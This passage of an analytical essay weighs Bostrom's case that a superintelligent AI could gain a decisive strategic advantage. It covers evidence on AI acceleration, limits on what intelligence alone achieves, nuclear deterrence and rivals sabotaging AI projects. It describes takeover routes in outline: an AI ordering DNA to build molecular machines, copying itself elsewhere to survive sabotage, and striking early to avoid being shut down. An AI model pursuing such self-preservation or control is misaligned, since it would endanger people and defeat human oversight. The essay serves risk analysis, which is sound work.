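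Faster progress also shortens leads, which weakens this argument. Suppose the leader has 20 discoveries that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival makes ten a year. The leader is two years ahead. If all research speeds up tenfold, the rival can make the same 20 discoveries in about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 200 secret discoveries, and it can't get them if most of its progress comes from work that everyone can read. Secrecy is therefore more promising for a project that already does a large share of the world's AI research, or one with enough government funding that it doesn't need to sell anything.

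### Is AI speeding up its own development?

By 2026 outsiders had some data on whether progress was accelerating. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

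This looks like the bend in Bostrom's curve, but a more ordinary explanation also fits the dates. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argued that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using plenty of spare computing power. The bend falls around March 2026, when OpenAI had a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep stretch reflects catching up, and the curve should flatten. gw does not claim to have proved this, but a few months of data are not enough to rule it out.

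Progress on broader measures has sped up too, though by much less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration on three measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of task.

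In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated Epoch AI's capabilities index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. Before and after its one acceleration, each company progressed at a roughly steady rate. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training in reasoning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration can be explained without AI agents that help with research. A recursive intelligence explosion should also keep accelerating, at least on a scale where equal steps mean equal gains, and nobody knows whether this index is such a scale.

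More direct evidence that AI helps the people who build it comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone therefore make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. In Bostrom's example, crossover is the point where total effort is twice what people supply by themselves, so on a crude reading Anthropic may already be close to it. The reading is crude because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which coding agents do not supply. Rivals also have coding agents, as Hanson would point out, so even a real crossover need not put one company ahead of the others.

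### What the gaps between developers look like

If nostalgebraist is right about the two bends, a major technique took about a year to produce the same speed-up at a second company. That delay is well within the range of Bostrom's historical lags and four times as long as the lead his main case requires. OpenAI led for a while and then lost the lead. The takeoff was too slow for its advantage to snowball, since a twofold speed-up is far too weak to make a one-year lead decisive.

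These comparisons rely mostly on models that companies have released, and a company could be further ahead in private. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's training losses because they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he remarked that labs rarely share such data. Even these curves cover only the first stage of training, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two companies with equal losses could therefore have finished models that differ widely in what they can do.

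In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter re-examined METR's graph of Anthropic models and made a rough estimate of the gap between public and unreleased models. Two models that appear to be unreleased have the same dates as public ones, and the scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. This is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. The commenter took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, so the estimate applies only to those pairs. A lab could be much further ahead with a model it has not released in any version.

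## Whether greater intelligence brings enough power to dominate

Even if one system gets far ahead of its rivals, Bostrom still has to show that being much more intelligent would enable it to take control. His evidence is human history. He writes that people dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with those of other animals (p. 91). Those faculties let people pass on knowledge, which built up over generations until it included spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. If such a small mental difference led to so much power, a machine with a far larger advantage over us should be able to dominate us.

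### People and other animals

Davis pointed out that the much greater growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no power comparable to that of humans. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, a chimpanzee's about 400 and a person's about 1,350. The thousandfold difference between mouse and chimpanzee gave chimpanzees little power, yet the threefold difference between chimpanzee and human came with control of the planet. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and humans to the gap between a human and a mouse, but Davis asked why it should not be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

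Power evidently doesn't rise smoothly with brain size. The value of the analogy depends on what changed between apes and people. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant suggested that the decisive gain was in storing and communicating information rather than in general intelligence. Another listed the main candidates in the scientific literature: handling symbols, nesting one thought inside another, and sharing goals with other people. If any of these is a threshold a species crosses only once, people have already crossed it, and a machine's extra intelligence would not necessarily bring another jump in power.

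The cultural explanation supports Bostrom's argument in one respect, because digital minds can copy what they learn, while people have to teach it. But it also weakens the comparison with animals. Chimpanzees cannot read our books or operate our machines, whereas people can use much of what an AI discovers, unless it keeps the discovery secret.

In MIRI's reply to Davis, Bensinger argued that the advantages Bostrom lists for machines, such as a millionfold speedup, imply much larger gaps than any between elephants and mice. Evolution would have had great difficulty producing these advantages, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about whether engineers can. He added that if one generation of random genetic mixing can produce an Einstein, deliberate design should be able to go much further. These are good reasons to distrust Davis's elephant example, but they apply equally to Bostrom's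 chimpanzee example. If natural history is a poor guide to machines, it can't show that they would dominate us either.

Davis also accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence entails "virtual omnipotence", enough to defeat the united efforts of eight billion people. Bensinger answered that an AI doesn't need to be all-powerful, since humans aren't either and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. He suggested that someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably come to dominate that world. That is plausible, but the traveller brings technology that already exists, while an AI that had done a thousand years of extra thinking would still need to get its designs built.

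### What intelligence cannot supply by itself

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Returns to intelligence diminish because other inputs become scarce. This is a separate claim from rising recalcitrance, which is the increasing difficulty of making a system smarter.

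Amodei was writing mainly about the benefits of an AI that respects the law. The last column of the table applies his list to an AI that is trying to take control.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Effect on an AI seeking control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments must run in sequence | Delays new weapons and machines |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few results to choose between them | Forces it to run experiments, which people may notice |
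| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | Makes long plans unreliable |
| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Binds it only as far as people can enforce their wishes |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Binds it permanently |

Human constraints make the greatest difference. Amodei notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, but a hostile one could skip clinical trials. But once people notice, they will try to stop it, and the outcome then depends on who is stronger.

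The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on these limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they argue that an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They expect machines to far outperform such people on few real-world tasks, unlike in chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't settle the prediction about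 persuasion, because no one in them stood to give away more than a pound.

They also expect new technology to spread slowly. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

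This is a strong argument about the economy but a weaker answer to Bostrom. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the people on the other side have comparable AI, while Bostrom asks what happens when they don't. Their analysis also excludes military AI, which a bid for world domination would probably use heavily.

### How much the bottlenecks cost

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is very good at writing code and the work doesn't depend on slow biological processes such as cell growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that successive generations of AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

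Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. An elasticity above 1 would mean that plentiful AI could largely stand in for scarce human work, while one this low means that the two are strong complements. A standard production function with equal weights on the two inputs shows what follows:

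output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and increasing A further adds almost nothing. Even if AI had nine-tenths of the weight, unlimited AI effort would only slightly more than double output.

The weights are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the elasticity at such extremes. More importantly, the ceiling exists only while H has to be human. A superintelligence could by definition do the remaining mental work better than people can, so extra AI effort would then raise both inputs. The study is therefore good evidence about tools that do part of a job, but much weaker evidence about a system that could do all of it. The flat total for app use is harder to dismiss, because better programmers can't give users more hours in the day.

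### Getting around the bottlenecks

Amodei expects the limits on intelligence to hold a powerful AI back at first, but he expects the AI to find more and more ways around them over time. It might replace slow experiments on live animals with tests on cells, or design an instrument to collect missing data. He cites CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, a delay caused by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of laboratory time.

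Bostrom takes a more extreme example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (p. 98). An AI works out how proteins fold, orders DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and pays someone to mix what arrives or tricks them into it. The result is a crude molecular machine that the AI uses to build better ones. Software has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but this has not led to such a machine. This suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the later steps, where designers have to learn what works by trial and error. Nobody knows how many fewer trials a superintelligence would need.

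Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will obliterate all such obstacles. They link to Amodei's essay as an example, which is a little unfair because he lists five obstacles himself. They also criticise people who treat an obstacle as the end of the discussion. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently. The two sides are therefore fairly close, but Amodei expects the obstacles to be overcome within years, while Kapoor and colleagues think the pace will depend on human and organisational change.

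The next few years should provide some evidence. If agents take over testing and deployment but releases still lag far behind coding, the obstacles are harder to remove than Amodei expects. If releases catch up, the 30% figure was a temporary effect of tools that did only part of the work. Open-ended research is another test, because agents can't check automatically whether they have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt such research on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The most informative measurement for the question of domination would be how long it takes to turn a new weapon design into working weapons, which coding studies can't measure.

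### The American nuclear monopoly

A technological lead doesn't bring domination unless its owner uses it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage or been able to get one (pp. 87–90). It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured something like this. Instead, in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted.

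Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back, and doubts that they would restrain an AI:

- A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. An AI might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and would then accept such gambles more readily.
- People follow moral rules and social roles, and they hesitate before irreversible acts with no precedent. An AI might have no such rules, and might foresee the consequences more clearly.
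- Conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. A single unified agent does not have this problem.
- Conquest by nuclear war would have had an appalling cost. A power that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted.

Bostrom claims only that these restraints might fail, which seems right, since an AI's intelligence doesn't determine whether it will want unlimited resources. The point about unity is less secure than it was in 2014, because teams of identical agents have since failed to act as one in experiments. It also applies only if the AI itself seizes power, since a government that owned a superintelligence would still consist of people who feared one another.

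The point about cost is the most persuasive, but it assumes an enormous superiority in actual weapons. For the first two years of its monopoly, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs. Its physicists were years ahead, but its factories had not yet built an arsenal that could have subdued the Soviet Union.

### Nuclear weapons against a superintelligent state

Today's great powers can destroy one another with nuclear weapons, so a state with superintelligence would have to neutralise its rivals' arsenals before it could dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes subnuclear dominance from a strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance could cripple its rivals' infrastructure or defeat their armies, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would remove their ability to retaliate, and only this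 level of advantage matches Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The paper suggests that AI might provide it by locating hidden submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with superintelligence will overpower all others. It quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But a state would need to build those factories first, and its rivals would see them being built.

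An attack on a nuclear arsenal also has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single survivor could destroy dozens of cities. Even at 99% per submarine, the attack fails about one time in ten. The chances may not be independent, though, because a sensor that could detect submarines throughout the oceans would probably expose all ten together. Even then, the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation and would have to trust its models. A cautious government might therefore never try, but an AI as willing to take risks as the one Bostrom describes might.

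### Rivals who act first

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower the others as completely as Spain's conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, and they conclude that no great power would wait for a rival to build it. They expect states to sabotage any project that comes close. Spies would find out what to target, and insiders or hackers would quietly spoil the training. If this failed, a state could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually the building itself. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

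It is hard to protect a project against all of this. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and building underground takes three to five times as long. Saboteurs could also act at any point during construction.

The proposal does not dispute Bostrom's last step but challenges the one before it, since rivals would stop the leader from finishing. It works only if rivals can see what the leader is doing in time to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign states to watch and disrupt the work. Frontier training is fairly easy to detect because it needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war under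 such a regime as high.

A rival's chance of stopping a project also depends on how fast the project's AI improves. In Bostrom's main case, getting from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, which is enough time for an alert rival to act. If the transition took a few days, the rival might learn of it only afterwards. Sabotage would also do little against an AI that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

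### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could do terrible harm without being able to rule the world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He adopts the usual standard for a catastrophe, which is roughly ten million deaths or more. This is a much lower threshold than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. An AI could cause a catastrophe with a single engineered disease, without having to defeat every army and then keep everyone under control.

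Most of the objections to domination therefore have less force against Sotala's claim. Destruction requires fewer factories and less cooperation than governing does, and nuclear weapons are little use against an attacker that nobody can locate. He also points out that an AI might act before it was sure of winning if it expected people to shut it down or a stronger AI to replace it. An AI that depends on people for electricity and chips would still have good reason not to kill them until machines could do that work.

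People might also give an AI power without a fight. Davis proposed that only conventional, well-understood programs should control power grids and nuclear weapons, and that every intelligent machine should have an off switch it cannot block. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that competing states could be this cautious, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it. They describe governments and companies handing over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until withdrawing the AI would wreck the economy or leave the country defenceless. An AI that gained power this way would not need a lead over other AIs or any of Bostrom's superpowers. The process would probably take years, so people would have time to take some of the authority back, although this would get harder with every system they handed over.
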